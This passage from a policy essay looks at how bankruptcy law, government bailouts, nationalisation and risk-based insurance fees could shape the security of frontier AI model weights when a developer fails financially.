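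In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee couldn't abandon a toxic waste site in violation of state laws that protected the public from a known hazard. The same principle might stop a trustee from leaving model weights unguarded, but only if a law clearly required someone to guard them.

The wording of such a law matters, because bankruptcy can cancel a debt more easily than an order to do something. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that Apex Oil had to clean up a polluted site in Illinois, at a cost of about $150m, even though it had already been through bankruptcy. The court decided that the order was not a debt, because the government was entitled to the clean-up and could not accept money instead.

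In *Bankruptcy Claim Dischargeability and Public Externalities*, Ohlrogge compared companies in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, the three states this court covers, with companies elsewhere. After the ruling, companies in the three states became more careful and released fewer toxic chemicals. This is good evidence that owners take more care when bankruptcy protects them less. It also supports Akey and Appel's finding that factories polluted more when their parent companies gained protection from clean-up costs.

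An AI law could require the holder of a frontier model to secure the weights and monitor their use, rather than just fining companies that don't. If a company became insolvent, a fine would be one more claim against it, whereas a duty to act could continue through the bankruptcy and apply to whoever held the weights next. The duty would still need funding, since a company that has closed down can't carry it out.

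### Would a rescue encourage gambling?

A government could avoid a dangerous bankruptcy by rescuing the developer, but the expectation of a rescue might make bankruptcy more likely. In the earlier example of a developer with $12bn of debt, lenders had good reason to oppose the training run. If they were sure the government would repay them in full, they would have no reason to object, and the government would bear their losses instead.

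Banks have behaved as this example predicts. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, studied German savings banks that lost their government guarantees after a decision in 2001. The banks then stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the possibility of a federal "backstop" in November 2025. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a bailout, and Altman backed away from the idea. Leicht argued in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI could benefit just from seeming too important to fail, because this would reassure investors and business partners. Expecting a rescue can make them less cautious even if none comes.

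Leicht thought a bailout unlikely for several reasons. OpenAI employs few people compared with the carmakers the government rescued in 2008 and 2009. If OpenAI failed, other companies could use its chips and hire its staff. AI is also unpopular with voters, and a crash would make its promised benefits less convincing.

He may underestimate the security argument. A government willing to let OpenAI's shareholders lose their money might still refuse to leave a model capable of serious cyberattacks guarded by an unpaid security team. Investors who understand this could expect at least some public help.

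In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over both companies if they fail financially. Public bodies resembling national laboratories would develop the models, and the computing would be run like a water or electricity utility. Public owners could limit training based on its costs and benefits instead of competing to impress investors. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and staff pay would follow civil-service rules.

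Public ownership would remove much of the commercial pressure to rush a release, but lower pay might drive away the security and safety staff the new owners needed most. It would also be expensive. Schneier and Sanders put the federal research portfolio at $200bn, and OpenAI's cash burn in 2026 alone would take up more than a fifth of that. A public laboratory could spend less by training fewer models, but it might still face pressure to race against China. A government could also misuse direct control of a powerful model.

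Wiping out shareholders prevents the rescue from rewarding their gamble, but it doesn't deter owners whose shares would be worthless anyway. The treatment of lenders and suppliers matters more, because they may be able to stop the gamble beforehand. A government that wanted these creditors to stay watchful would have to impose losses on them. Schneier and Sanders don't discuss them.

A narrower rescue would avoid much of this problem. The government could pay only to guard the weights and monitor existing customers' use until it approved a buyer or shut the models down. It would not repay the developer's debts or finance new training. Lenders could then expect the government to protect the public but not to repay their loans.

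The government could also charge developers in advance for the protection it provides. In his 2024 paper, Trout proposed that the government insure against disasters too large for private insurers, charge each developer according to its risk and use the fees to fund safety research. He concedes in his later paper that governments often set such prices badly. The American programmes for terrorism and nuclear accidents, for example, charge roughly flat rates.

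A flat fee wouldn't discourage a developer from taking bigger risks as its money ran out. A fee that rose as the developer's finances weakened would match the danger better, but it would also use up cash the developer needed to survive. The government could avoid this by collecting a large deposit while the developer had plenty of money and returning part of it each year that the developer met testing and security requirements.
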